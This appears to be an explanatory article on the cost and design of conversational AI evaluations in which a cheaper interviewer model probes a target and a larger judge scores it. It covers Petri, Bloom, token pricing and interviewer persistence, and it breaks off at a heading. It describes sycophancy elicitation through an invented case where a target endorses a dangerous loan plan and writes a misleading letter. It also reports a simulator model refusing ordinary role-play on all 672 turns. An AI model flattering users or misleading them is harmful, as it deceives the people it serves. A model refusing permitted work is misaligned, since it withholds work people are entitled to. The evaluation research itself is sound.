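# Using a cheaper model to conduct AI evaluation conversations and a larger model to score them

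## The three roles in a conversational evaluation and the case for splitting them

A conversational evaluation is a test of an AI model in which someone talks with the model for several turns and someone then assesses how it behaved. Developers and outside testers use such tests to look for tendencies that a single question may not bring out, such as flattery, deception or resistance to being switched off. Increasingly the "someone" in both places is another language model. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post with which the developer of the Claude models released a testing tool of that name, the researchers give a practical reason for automating the assessment. A round of tests produces hundreds or thousands of conversations, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long, and people cannot read them all. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write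 and in which providers charge.)

A conversational evaluation has three roles. The target is the model being tested. The interviewer converses with the target, usually posing as an ordinary user. The judge reads the finished conversation and scores it. One model can serve as both interviewer and judge, but some testers use a cheaper model to interview and a larger one to judge, an arrangement called a split pipeline.

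### An invented example

Suppose a tester wants to know how sycophantic a target is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. In a short brief, she tells the interviewer to play Martin, who plans to borrow against his house to buy forty vending machines, has no agreement with any site that would take them, and wants to hear that the plan is brilliant. The target receives only a message from someone called Martin asking what it thinks of the plan.

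The target's first reply is sound. It points out the missing agreements and asks what happens to the house if the machines stand idle. The interviewer, in character, complains that his brother-in-law was just as negative and that he had hoped for someone with imagination. The target then calls the plan bold and moves the risks to the last line of its reply. When Martin asks for a letter that will persuade his wife to sign for the loan, the target writes one that doesn't mention the sites.

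The transcript is the stored record of all this. The judge receives it with a rubric, which is a set of written instructions that define each score. In this example, a 1 means an honest assessment throughout, and a 10 means the target warmly endorsed a plan it had itself recognised as dangerous. The judge gives an 8 and cites the letter.

One conversation is weak evidence, so the tester runs a hundred, with different users and different bad plans, and decides in advance that a score of 7 or more counts as sycophancy. If 34 conversations reach that threshold, the elicitation rate is 34 per cent. This rate depends on the interviewer as well as the target. If Martin had thanked the target for its first reply and left, the judge would have correctly given the same target a 1.

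### Why one role is live and the other offline

The interviewer writes its messages during the conversation, and both it and the target read the earlier messages before responding. If the interviewer's second message changes, so does the target's second reply, and after a few turns the new conversation may have little in common with the original.

The judge scores a finished transcript, so a tester who distrusts a score can give the same transcript to another judge, give it to the same judge with a clearer rubric, or read it herself. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a page of Petri's current documentation, describes a command that rescores a stored log with a different judge model without running the interviewer or the target again. But to try a different interviewer, the tester has to hold the conversations again.

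The pilot study that Anthropic published with Petri illustrates the size of this asymmetry. Each of five models interviewed every target on 111 scenarios, producing 555 conversations per target. The same five models then scored every conversation, for 2,775 scores per target. Each extra interviewer required 111 new conversations per target, while extra judges could score the existing ones.

### How Petri works

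Petri is open-source. Its makers call each run an audit and the interviewer an auditor. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which checks the model for unwanted behaviour. The company has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short passage in plain language that tells the interviewer what to test and often whom to play. The brief about Martin is one. The home page of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, offers more than 170 ready-made seeds, and testers can write their own. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the rest of the procedure. The interviewer plans a scenario from the seed, writes the target's system message (the standing instructions that a model reads before any user speaks), declares any tools the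 scenario needs and sends the opening message. When the target calls a tool, no code runs, and the interviewer makes up the result. After each response from the target, the interviewer sends the next message or tool result. This continues until the interviewer ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

The interviewer can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. After the target's sound first reply, it could return to the start and have Martin leave out the house. Only the interviewer would still have the discarded branch in its context, so it could compare the two replies. Besides keeping up a character, then, the interviewer in Petri has to decide which approaches are exhausted, which deserve another attempt and when to stop.

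When the conversation ends, the judge gets the complete transcript, including abandoned branches, on a single timeline with branch points marked and messages numbered. It scores each dimension of the rubric, such as unprompted sycophancy or deception of the user, from 1 to 10 and justifies its scores by citing particular messages. The first release had 36 dimensions and the current one has 38. Anthropic built the original judge to extract quotations and then write its summary from them, because a judge that had to quote first invented far fewer details.

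Most dimensions concern the target. A few concern the audit itself: whether the interviewer set up a valid scenario, whether the two models kept repeating themselves, and how plausible the setting looked. Meridian Labs tells users to check these before trusting any score about the target.

The tester names a separate model for each of the three roles. An optional fourth role, called realism, screens the interviewer's moves and rejects implausible ones. By default, the interviewer's model also does this screening, so choosing a cheaper interviewer means the cheaper model screens its own moves.

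### How Bloom works

Petri explores many behaviours at once. Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
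2. Ideation. A model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. Rollout. The interviewer plays out each scenario, supplying the user's messages and any tool results, until it reaches the limit on turns or has drawn out the behaviour.
4. Judgment. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and scores some secondary qualities as well. A further model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set.

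Bloom's elicitation rate is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more. Its interviewer cannot roll back, because the aim is to run many scenarios naturally and count the results, without steering each one towards an outcome. The interviewer still does a little of the judge's work, since it must recognise the behaviour if a rollout is to stop once the behaviour has appeared. Bloom also allows static tests, in which every target receives the same single question, word for word. In these tests the interviewer only delivers text written by another stage, so the choice of interviewer model hardly matters.

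Each stage of Bloom can use a different model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation that runs on Petri, lowers the default limit to 15 turns and leaves rollback off. It groups understanding and ideation under one role called "scenarios" and keeps interviewer, target and judge separate. The scenarios model also writes the judge's rubric, with descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. This complicates the split between a cheap model and an expensive one, because a tester who chooses a cheaper scenarios model will have a strong judge applying a rubric that a weaker model wrote.

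### What the tool makers advise

These tools' developers recommend using different models for different roles, but their advice gives less support for a cheap interviewer than their example commands do.

The commands in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the interviewer and Claude Opus 4.6, from a larger and more expensive line of models, as the judge. One example also sets reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through in writing before it answers, to low for the interviewer and high for the judge. *First audit*, a tutorial for an earlier version of Petri, likewise used Sonnet 4 as the interviewer and Opus 4 as the judge.

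The guidelines beneath the commands favor the opposite approach. Meridian Labs calls the choice of model for each role more important than any other setting, recommends "a strong reasoning-capable model" as interviewer, and warns that "a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits." For the judge, it recommends the strongest model available, because weaker judges give noisier scores that can hide real differences between targets. It adds that high reasoning effort is affordable for the judge, which uses the extra tokens once per audit rather than at every turn, as the interviewer would.

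The two halves are consistent if Sonnet counts as a strong model that happens to cost less than Opus. On that reading, Meridian Labs endorses going down one tier and setting reasoning low, but not using the cheapest model available. Its documentation example for testing six targets in a row includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, as a target and never as the interviewer. Meridian Labs bases this advice on experience and provides no comparison of pairings to support it.

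The documentation for SimpleAudit, a lighter tool from the Norwegian research centre Simula, contains the most direct suggestion of a split. Its example code uses GPT-4o as the judge and includes an optional setting for a separate interviewer, filled in with GPT-4o mini and accompanied by the comment "Can be a cheaper/faster model". But the setting is switched off in the example, and if a tester leaves it off, the judge's model fills both roles. On the same page, Simula defends this default as the option supported by evidence.

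Price aside, Simula also warns against using the strongest interviewer by default, because one that is too strong drives even safe targets down to the lowest scores and erases the differences between targets that SimpleAudit exists to measure. It advises matching the interviewer to the range of targets. In the experiments behind the tool, reported in *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) required both interviewer and judge to be at least as capable as the target, reasoning that a weaker model cannot reliably probe or grade a stronger one. Meridian Labs departs from that rule without comment in its series of six targets, using Sonnet 4.6 to interview the last one, Opus 4.6. Tool makers therefore differ in practice on whether an interviewer may be weaker than its target, which matters to anyone who tests a developer's best model with a cheaper interviewer.

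Gupta and colleagues could have split the roles between models in Bloom, but they used Claude Opus 4.1 in every evaluator stage for their published benchmarks. They ran four behaviours on 16 models, with three sets of 100 rollouts for each combination. This came to 19,200 rollouts, a scale at which a cheaper interviewer would have been tempting.

### The argument in five premises

The full case for a split pipeline has five empirical premises, and a tester could well accept some and reject others.

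1. *The conversation uses most of the evaluator's tokens.* "Evaluator" here covers the interviewer and the judge together. The interviewer reads the growing history again at each turn, and the judge reads the finished transcript once. If the judge turned out to be the larger expense, a cheaper interviewer would save little.

2. *Conducting the conversation depends more on disposition than on size.* A disposition is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do when it tries. Martin's complaint about his brother-in-law took no great intelligence. It took an interviewer that did not accept a sensible answer and go home. The early interviewers at Anthropic failed in just this way, some browbeating the target and others dropping a promising line after one setback, and the researchers improved the balance by revising prompts and tools. The same researchers also hold that the interviewer's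 capability sets a limit on what Petri can find, especially where it must simulate complicated software, so the premise is more plausible for plain talk than for technical settings.

3. *A cheaper interviewer therefore yields much the same results.* "The same results" can mean the same elicitation rate, or only the same ranking of targets. A tester choosing between two models can live with the weaker sense. One who publishes a rate, or who has to show that a behaviour is absent, needs the stronger.

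4. *Scoring improves with capability.* The judge has to hold a long and branching record in view and apply dozens of definitions to it consistently. If larger models do this better, the money saved on the conversation has somewhere useful to go.

5. *Faults in the two stages can be told apart and repaired separately.* If the judge overlooked what was missing from Martin's letter, the tester rescores the stored transcript. If Martin gave up too soon, she replaces the interviewer and holds the conversation again. For that she must first notice that he gave up, and a timid interviewer facing a sycophantic target can leave behind the same transcript as a timid interviewer facing an honest one.

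## What the split saves

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output), and an output token usually costs several times as much as an input token. The first premise, that the conversation uses most of the evaluator's tokens, is based on the interviewer having to reread the conversation. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the tester pays for the whole history again at every turn.

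### Counting the tokens

Suppose a conversation lasts n turns and each turn adds t tokens, counting the interviewer's message and the target's reply together. Before its first message the interviewer has no history to read. Before the second it reads t tokens, before the third 2t, and before the last (n − 1)t. The total is

t × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = t·n(n − 1)/2

The judge reads t·n tokens of transcript plus the rubric, so its reading grows linearly with the conversation's length. The interviewer's reading grows with the square of that length, because the interviewer rereads the conversation before each turn.

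In a 30-turn conversation where the interviewer writes 200 tokens a turn and the target writes 600, t is 800. The interviewer reads 348,000 tokens and writes 6,000. The judge reads 30,000 tokens, including a 6,000-token rubric, and writes perhaps 2,000 tokens of scores and reasons. The interviewer accounts for 92 per cent of the evaluator's tokens, even before counting its instructions, which it also rereads every turn.

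The premise that the interviewer reads more tokens than the judge fails for short conversations. In this example, a five-turn conversation requires the interviewer to read 8,000 tokens and the judge to read 10,000, most of them from the rubric. The interviewer's total passes the judge's at the sixth turn.

In logged token counts, the interviewer also uses more than the judge, though by a smaller margin than the formula predicts. Gautam and colleagues recorded an average of 717,000 tokens per Petri run: 467,000 for the interviewer, 139,000 for the judge and 111,000 for the target. SimpleAudit averaged 422,000 on the same scenarios, with 34 per cent used by the interviewer, 18 per cent by the judge and 48 per cent by the target. Excluding the target, the interviewer used 77 per cent of the tokens in Petri and about 65 per cent in SimpleAudit. The seven simpler simulated users priced in *UserProxyBench*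 (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) also read far more than they wrote, by a factor of 6 to 95.

### The price of one conversation

On Anthropic's price list for late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, the larger model, costs exactly twice as much. For the 30-turn example this gives:

| Role | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
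|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | $0.76 | $1.51 |
| Judge | $0.08 | $0.16 |

Using Opus as both interviewer and judge costs $1.67 per conversation. Splitting the roles, with Sonnet interviewing and Opus judging, costs $0.92, which is 45 per cent less. Using Sonnet for both costs $0.84, only eight cents less than the split, which is a good reason to keep Opus as the judge.

Judging can cost even less in batches, because Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests that can wait for an answer. Batching is impractical for the interviewer, which would have to wait thirty times in a row. Opus 5.5 judging in batches costs $0.08 per transcript, the same as Sonnet 5.5 judging immediately.

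Shortening the conversation saves more than changing the model. Cutting it from 30 turns to 15 reduces the tokens the interviewer reads from 348,000 to 84,000. An Opus interviewer then costs $0.40, about half of what a Sonnet interviewer costs at 30 turns. But the shorter conversation will miss any behaviour that only appears later, such as at turn 20. Meridian Labs names the turn limit and compaction as Petri's two main cost settings. Compaction condenses the earlier history when the interviewer's context fills up.

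The price gap can also be much wider than twofold. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. As the interviewer, it would cost $0.04 per conversation and reduce the evaluator's bill to $0.20.

### When the saving shrinks

All these figures assume that the tester pays full price each time the interviewer rereads the history. She can usually avoid this with prompt caching, where the provider stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges less to read it again. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, reading a cached token costs 5 per cent of the normal input price, and storing one for five minutes costs 125 per cent.

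Caching suits a growing conversation because each request begins with the whole of the previous one. Of the interviewer's 348,000 input tokens, only 23,200 are new, and the other 324,800 come from the cache. An Opus interviewer now costs $0.30 and a Sonnet one $0.15. The split costs $0.31, compared with $0.46 for Opus in both roles. It still saves a third, but the saving is now 15 cents, down from 76. The premise is right about tokens, but once caching works, the interviewer no longer accounts for most of the split's cost, because the judge costs $0.16, slightly more than the Sonnet interviewer.

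The token counts from Petri support the same conclusion. Gautam and colleagues recorded 306,000 of the interviewer's 467,000 tokens as cached reads. At the Opus rates, with fresh input at the normal price, the interviewer would cost about $0.88 and the judge about $0.54. Replacing the interviewer with Sonnet would save 31 per cent of the total. These prices are illustrative, because the researchers ran local Qwen models. Caching can also make a large model affordable in a long task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 checked benchmark tasks for faults at an average of about $0.60 each. The cost was this low mostly because the agent read between 100,000 and 600,000 tokens from the cache at a tenth of the normal price.

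Because caches expire, a slow interviewer can raise the target's cost as well as its own. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) modified Petri so that the interviewer drafted several candidate messages at every turn and revised them before sending one. This took so long that the target's five-minute cache expired between turns. Storing text in the cache rose from 36 per cent of the target's cost in a lighter version of the procedure to 78 per cent in a heavier one. If the cache expires at every turn, the tester pays 125 per cent of the input price for the whole history each time, which is more than it would pay without caching. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price.

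The cost of hidden reasoning is harder to predict. The provider bills a model's reasoning as output even when the user never sees it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of benchmark runs with reasoning enabled. The share should be lower in a long conversation, where the model has more to read, but reasoning can still determine whether the split saves money.

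If the interviewer in the cached example also generates 1,000 reasoning tokens per turn, and earlier reasoning is dropped from the history, the reasoning adds $0.60 per conversation for Opus and $0.30 for Sonnet. The split then saves more than it did without reasoning, costing $0.61 per conversation compared with $1.06 with an Opus interviewer. But the saving disappears if Sonnet needs 2,500 reasoning tokens per turn where Opus needs 1,000.

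A smaller model can use more tokens than a larger one. On the problems in *OckBench* (2025), a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters used an average of 116,200 tokens and got 21.5 per cent right, while the 397-billion-parameter version used 26,200 and got 67.5 per cent right. Those problems have correct answers, and a model that struggles can keep using tokens to look for one. A conversation in which someone complains about a brother-in-law has no such answer, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold there.

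*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that made 336 comparisons between models on a task. In about one in three, the model with the lower list price actually cost more.

Per-token prices are not directly comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that routes requests to different models, reports that Qwen-3.5-9B's tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models' tokenizers for the same text. At half the price per token, such a model would cost about the same for input. Comparing the bills from a few pilot conversations with each model is more informative than comparing list prices.

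Repeated judging also reduces the percentage saved. A judge may give the same transcript different scores, so some testers average several. Without caching, five scores per transcript raise the Opus judge's cost from $0.16 to $0.80 and reduce the split's saving from 45 per cent to 33 per cent. If the judge reads the transcript from a cache after the first score, five scores cost $0.37. If the conversation is cached as well, the split saves 22 per cent.

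In the accounts that Ahlqvist and colleagues published, Petri's own judge and one further scorer made up only 2 to 5 per cent of the cost of producing the conversations, although many of those conversations used the expensive drafting procedure. But the researchers also had models compare the realism of each conversation with that of records of real use. In their experiments on coding agents, producing the conversations cost $10,000 and these comparisons cost $33,200, largely because the same conversations were compared many times. A cheaper interviewer would have barely reduced the cost of the comparisons.

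Gautam and colleagues also accept reversing the usual split to save money, pairing a strong interviewer with a smaller judge, as long as the judge is at least as large as their 35-billion-parameter tier. In the cached example with one score per transcript, a cheaper judge saves eight cents, compared with fifteen for a cheaper interviewer.

### Cost per behaviour found

For a tester looking for examples of a behaviour, the natural measure is the average cost of each example found, which is the cost of a conversation divided by the elicitation rate. The split lowers this average if the cheaper interviewer's elicitation rate, as a fraction of the larger one's, exceeds the split's cost as a fraction of the larger pipeline's. In the original example without caching, the split costs $0.92 and the larger pipeline costs $1.67, so the cheaper interviewer's rate must be more than about 55 per cent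 of the larger one's.

Suppose an Opus interviewer elicits the behaviour in 40 of 100 conversations and a Sonnet interviewer in 25. The evaluator's bill is $167 with Opus and $92 with the split, so the split seems cheaper per example, at $3.66 compared with $4.18.

But the target also rereads the history each time it answers, taking in 354,000 tokens per conversation and writing 18,000. At Opus prices that costs $1.78, more than the interviewer and judge together. With the target included, 100 conversations cost $345 with the Opus interviewer, or $8.62 per example, and $269 with the split, or $10.77 per example. The split is now more expensive per example, even though the findings are the same. To break even, the cheaper interviewer has to keep about 78 per cent of the larger one's elicitation rate.

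The next table gives this break-even share for the variations above. The larger pipeline always uses Opus 5.5 in both evaluator roles, and the split uses Sonnet 5.5 as interviewer unless the row names another model. Where the conversation is cached, the target also reads it from the cache.

| Variation | Break-even share, evaluator only | Break-even share, with a target at Opus prices |
|---|---|---|
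| No caching, one score | 55% | 78% |
| No caching, five scores | 67% | 82% |
| Caching, one score | 67% | 85% |
| Caching, five scores | 78% | 88% |
| Caching, both interviewers reason for 1,000 tokens a turn | 58% | 72% |
| Caching, Sonnet reasons for 2,500 tokens a turn and Opus for 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Caching, Haiku 5.5 as interviewer | 37% | 71% |

Haiku's input price is a twentieth of Sonnet's, but the last row shows that, with the target included, it must still keep 71 per cent of the Opus interviewer's elicitation rate. Even a free interviewer would have to keep 70 per cent, because changing the interviewer doesn't reduce the money spent on the target and the judge. A cheaper target lowers the threshold, and a target that reasons at length raises it.

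Cost per example is a suitable measure when the tester is searching for examples of a behaviour, because she can make up for a miss by holding another conversation. If she needs ten transcripts of a model flattering someone into a bad loan, she may not care whether they came from 25 attempts or 40. But the measure doesn't account for variety, so ten versions of the same easy find count as ten finds. And if the cheaper interviewer can't elicit a particular behaviour, holding more conversations won't help.

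The measure is the wrong one for estimating frequency. Suppose the Sonnet interviewer elicits the behaviour 25 per cent of the time and the Opus interviewer 40 per cent. If the tester spent her savings on going from 100 Sonnet conversations to 400, the standard error would fall from 4.3 percentage points to 2.2. The estimate would stay near 25 per cent, because it measures how often the target misbehaves with the Sonnet interviewer.

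Methods that are good at finding examples of concerning behaviour can also make its measured rate meaningless. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the audit limit from 30 turns to 235 and let the interviewer roll back and try several branches. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the cost per audit from $0.93 to $24.90. On all three targets tested, the most worrying branch of each audit scored higher for concerning behaviour than the ordinary single conversation did. This helps someone looking for failures, but the worst of several attempts is not representative of how the target usually behaves.

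### Costs outside the token bill

*Waiting time.* A 30-turn conversation requires 30 calls to the interviewer and 30 to the target, and each has to finish before the next begins. An interviewer that takes ten seconds longer per message adds five minutes to every conversation, while the same delay in the judge adds only ten seconds. If speed matters, a smaller interviewer may be worth using even when it saves little money. The alternative is to pay for faster output from a large model. Anthropic offers Opus 5.5 at up to two and a half times the usual output speed for twice the price.

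*Rate limits.* Testers normally run many conversations at once, and Meridian Labs finds that the provider's request limits, rather than the tester's own computers, usually determine how many. Setting the number too high triggers retries that slow the whole run. If the provider limits each model separately, a split lets the interviewer and judge draw on different limits. This doesn't help if the cheaper interviewer is the same model as the target.

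*Context for abandoned branches.* Petri's judge also reads the abandoned branches, so Meridian Labs tells testers to choose a judge whose context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) has room for them all. At 800 tokens a turn, an audit of 235 turns comes to 188,000 tokens before the rubric is added. Scoring each branch separately avoids one very long prompt, but the judge then rereads any opening the branches share. Long histories can also raise the price of a cheap interviewer. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request over 100,000 tokens, including the cached part, and the example conversation would exceed that limit after about 125 turns.

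Meridian Labs advises testers to drop or rerun conversations that do badly on Petri's checks of the audit itself. If a share f of conversations fails, each usable one costs 1/(1 − f) times as much. The split saves 15 per cent with caching and the target included, so if Sonnet fails as interviewer in 15 per cent of conversations and Opus in none, reruns alone cancel the saving.

Human reviewers' time costs far more than any of this. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes working out whether a suspicious transcript reflects an honest target or an incompetent interviewer. That review costs $5, which equals the saving from 33 conversations with caching. If the cheaper interviewer produces one more transcript like this in every 33 conversations, the tester loses money.

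*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the cost of an evaluation as c_H·B + c_L·M, where people label B items at c_H each to calibrate the judge, and the judge scores M items at c_L each. When c_L is tiny compared with c_H, the judge's price is negligible in the comparison with purely human review. Whether automated judging saves money then depends on how many human labels it takes to establish how far the judge can be trusted.

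## Persistence in conversation as a disposition

The second premise in the case for a split is that how well an interviewer conducts the conversation depends more on its tendencies than on its size. The most important tendency is persistence, meaning how far the interviewer keeps pursuing its assigned goal after a refusal or setback. The Martin who complained about his brother-in-law was persistent, and if he had accepted the target's first reply, the tester would never have learned that one complaint could make the target reverse its position.

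If persistence is a disposition, a tester can get it from a cheap model with the right prompt or training, but if it is an ability that grows with model size, she has to pay for a larger model.

### Traits that resemble persistence

An interviewer can fail for reasons other than giving up, and each has a different remedy.

A model may be unwilling to play the role at all. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on user simulators (models that play the human side of a conversation), describes a persuasion exercise in which the simulator had to hold a position, consider the other party's arguments and say whether it had changed its mind. Claude Opus 5 refused on all 672 turns and wrote nothing, while Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, answered the same input without difficulty. The software replaced each missing reply with a stock sentence and gave the persuading model no reward, so every model that faced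 Opus 5 scored 0.00. These scores reflect the simulator's refusal, though they could be mistaken for a measure of the persuaders' ability.

Pushiness is how forceful each attempt is, and persistence is whether another attempt follows. Martin is persistent but not pushy if he brings up the plan four times in four friendly ways. If he rages at the first reply and logs off, he is pushy but does not persist.

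Finding a new approach takes skill. Martin can ask "but isn't it brilliant?" ten times and never think of asking for the letter to his wife. An interviewer can also lose track of the goal. After twenty turns about vending-machine suppliers, the brief is far back in the context, and the interviewer may keep discussing suppliers until the turn limit.

A model can stay in a conversation without persisting in its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a model the conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with what the customer wrote. Customers who ended up not buying expressed resistance in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but in only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were nearly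 twice as likely as the real ones to be weighing up the purchase. Real non-buyers said "not now" and stopped, while the simulated ones stayed and asked about the price. If such a model were an interviewer whose goal was to resist a sale, it would keep talking but stop pursuing the goal.

### Three tests for a disposition

Three kinds of evidence would support calling persistence a disposition:

1. Prompting or training changes it while the model's size stays the same.
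2. It does not rise steadily as models become more capable.
3. The model can describe the right move when someone asks, yet fails to make it in the conversation.

None of these is conclusive alone, because training can add ability as well as change habits, an uneven trend across models may come from a poor measure, and describing a move is often easier than making it at the right moment. But if all three agreed, the premise would be well supported.

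### What giving up costs

A simple model shows how much persistence could matter. Suppose the target yields to each attempt with probability h, which stands for the interviewer's skill as well as the target's weakness. After each refusal, the interviewer quits with probability g. To get from one attempt to the next, the target has to refuse and the interviewer has to carry on, which happens with probability

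r = (1 − h)(1 − g)

The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is h, on the second hr, on the third hr², and so on. The chance of success within n attempts is the sum:

h(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = h(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As an illustration with invented numbers, a less skilful but persistent interviewer might have h = 0.10 and g = 0.10, while a more skilful one that gives up easily might have h = 0.15 and g = 0.50.

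| Attempts allowed | Plain but persistent | Skilful but quick to quit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 46% | 26% |

The skilful interviewer has the higher success rate if there is time for only one or two attempts. By the third it is slightly behind, and further attempts hardly help because it has usually quit by then. If it still quit after half of its failed attempts, it would need h = 0.30, three times the plain interviewer's chance per attempt, to match the plain interviewer over ten attempts. Reducing its g to 0.10 would help more, raising its success rate to 59 per cent. If a better prompt can do that, the improvement costs the tester almost nothing.

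The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, which overstates the success rate of an interviewer that repeats itself. If the plain interviewer only rewords the same request and each refusal halves h, its success rate over ten attempts falls from 46 to 17 per cent, well below the quitter's. Persistence is useful when the later attempts differ from the earlier ones.

It also matters much less for some targets and scenarios than others. With ten attempts, lowering g from 0.50 to 0.10 raises success from 18 to 46 per cent when h is 0.10. The same change raises it only from 89 to 98 per cent when h is 0.80, and from 2 to 6 per cent when h is 0.01. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores varied in a similar pattern when they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or hardly ever brought out the behaviour gave consistent scores, while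 scores for those in between could change with small differences in the conversation. An interviewer's habits can affect the result most in that middle group.

Persistence makes little difference when testing for self-preferential bias, one of Bloom's test behaviours. The target has to pick the best of several options, such as research abstracts, and learns that one is its own. A biased target picks its own straight away. Gupta and colleagues found that a more forceful, persuasive or manipulative interviewer did not elicit more of this bias, whatever the length of the conversation.

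More turns did not reliably help either. The researchers' descriptions differ. In one, success tends to fall beyond a single turn because the target gets a chance to take back its first answer. In another, scores level off after two turns, and in a third, returns diminish beyond ten turns for Claude Sonnet 4. It would be a mistake to apply any of this to sycophancy, where a target that starts out honest may give way only after several complaints.

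The same experiments also showed a kind of early stopping that g leaves out. In 45 per cent of 25-turn runs, the interviewer ended the conversation because it declared too soon that the target had shown the behaviour. This was a misjudgment rather than giving up after a refusal, so a more determined interviewer with the same poor judgment would make the same mistake. Jain and Sandhu also report premature stopping in UserProxyBench, so a tester who sees short conversations should check why they ended before rewriting the prompt to demand more effort.

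### What prompting can change

Petri's early interviewers gave up too soon or pushed the target too hard. When a target refused, they tended to ask again in much the same way or increase the pressure, which usually led to more refusals. They seldom rolled the conversation back to try something else. The researchers at Anthropic rewrote the system prompt to encourage earlier and more strategic rollbacks. They now describe rollback as working reasonably well, though they still call the balance between passive and pushy imperfect.

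This fits well with persistence being a disposition. The interviewer already had the tool, and the same kind of model used it better after its instructions changed. But Anthropic doesn't report how often interviewers gave up before and after the change, and it revised the tools along with the prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Prompts can even change which interviewer looks best. In Anthropic's pilot study, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini elicited much more misaligned behaviour than the other four interviewers with an earlier version of the prompt. After later experiments, the researchers found it hard to say that any of the five was better. They don't explain o4-mini's early lead, which could have come from persistence, pushiness or a lucky match with the wording.

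Chen's attempt to repair his simulated customers was less successful. He told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This reduced its average bias towards buying five-fold, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulator was now too cold when playing people who went on to buy. The instruction made it produce brush-offs easily but didn't provide the information needed to predict which customers would give them.

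The same could happen if an interviewer's brief includes an instruction never to give up. The interviewer may well press on more often, but the instruction doesn't specify which refusals are worth another attempt.

### Why a good assistant may be a poor user

Most interviewers are models that developers trained as assistants, to help the other party get what they want, but playing Martin means pursuing Martin's own goals. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training for one role harms performance in the other. The researchers used most of a set of about 384,000 real ChatGPT conversations to train UserLM, which writes the human's messages instead of the assistant's. They trained versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of size).

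One of their experiments comes close to measuring persistence directly. The simulated user asked a question, such as who sang a certain song. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and suggested exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The researchers counted how often, across 2,000 questions, the simulated user declined the suggestion and kept to its question.

| Simulated user | Trained as | Kept to its question |
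|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Assistant | 55% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Assistant | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | Assistant | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Assistant | 71% |
| UserLM, 1 billion parameters | User | 94% |
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | User | 95% |

Training a model as a user raised its score more than increasing its size did. Llama assistants scored 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 8 billion. UserLM, a Llama trained as a user, scored 94 per cent at 1 billion parameters and barely higher at 8 billion. When Naous and colleagues started from the assistant versions of Llama and trained those as users, both sizes reached about 98 per cent, so earlier assistant training did not prevent high scores.

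Size has mixed effects among the assistants. The larger Llama did better, but GPT-4o was easier to distract than GPT-4o mini. When simulating the user, GPT-4o also broke role more often. When the assistant asked it to supply the answer to a multiple-choice question, it avoided doing so only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

Naous and colleagues suspect that assistant training makes models sycophantic, so that they favour pleasing the other party over following the original instruction. They write that a user "must maintain a certain stubbornness" about what they came for. The sycophancy explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it separately. In the song example, GPT-4o should have said "no thanks, I just want to know who sang it", a sentence it could easily write, so the failure looks more like a tendency than a missing ability.

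GPT-4o dropped its goal after 29 per cent of diversions, GPT-4o mini after 11 per cent and the larger UserLM after 5 per cent. Using these rates as g in the model of giving up, with h at 0.10 for all three, gives success rates over ten attempts of 27, 44 and 54 per cent. These results are only illustrative, because the experiment contains a single friendly diversion, whereas a target under test may refuse flatly several times. Still, they show how a modest difference in the chance of giving up after each setback can add up to a large difference in the elicitation rate.

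### Size and resemblance to real people

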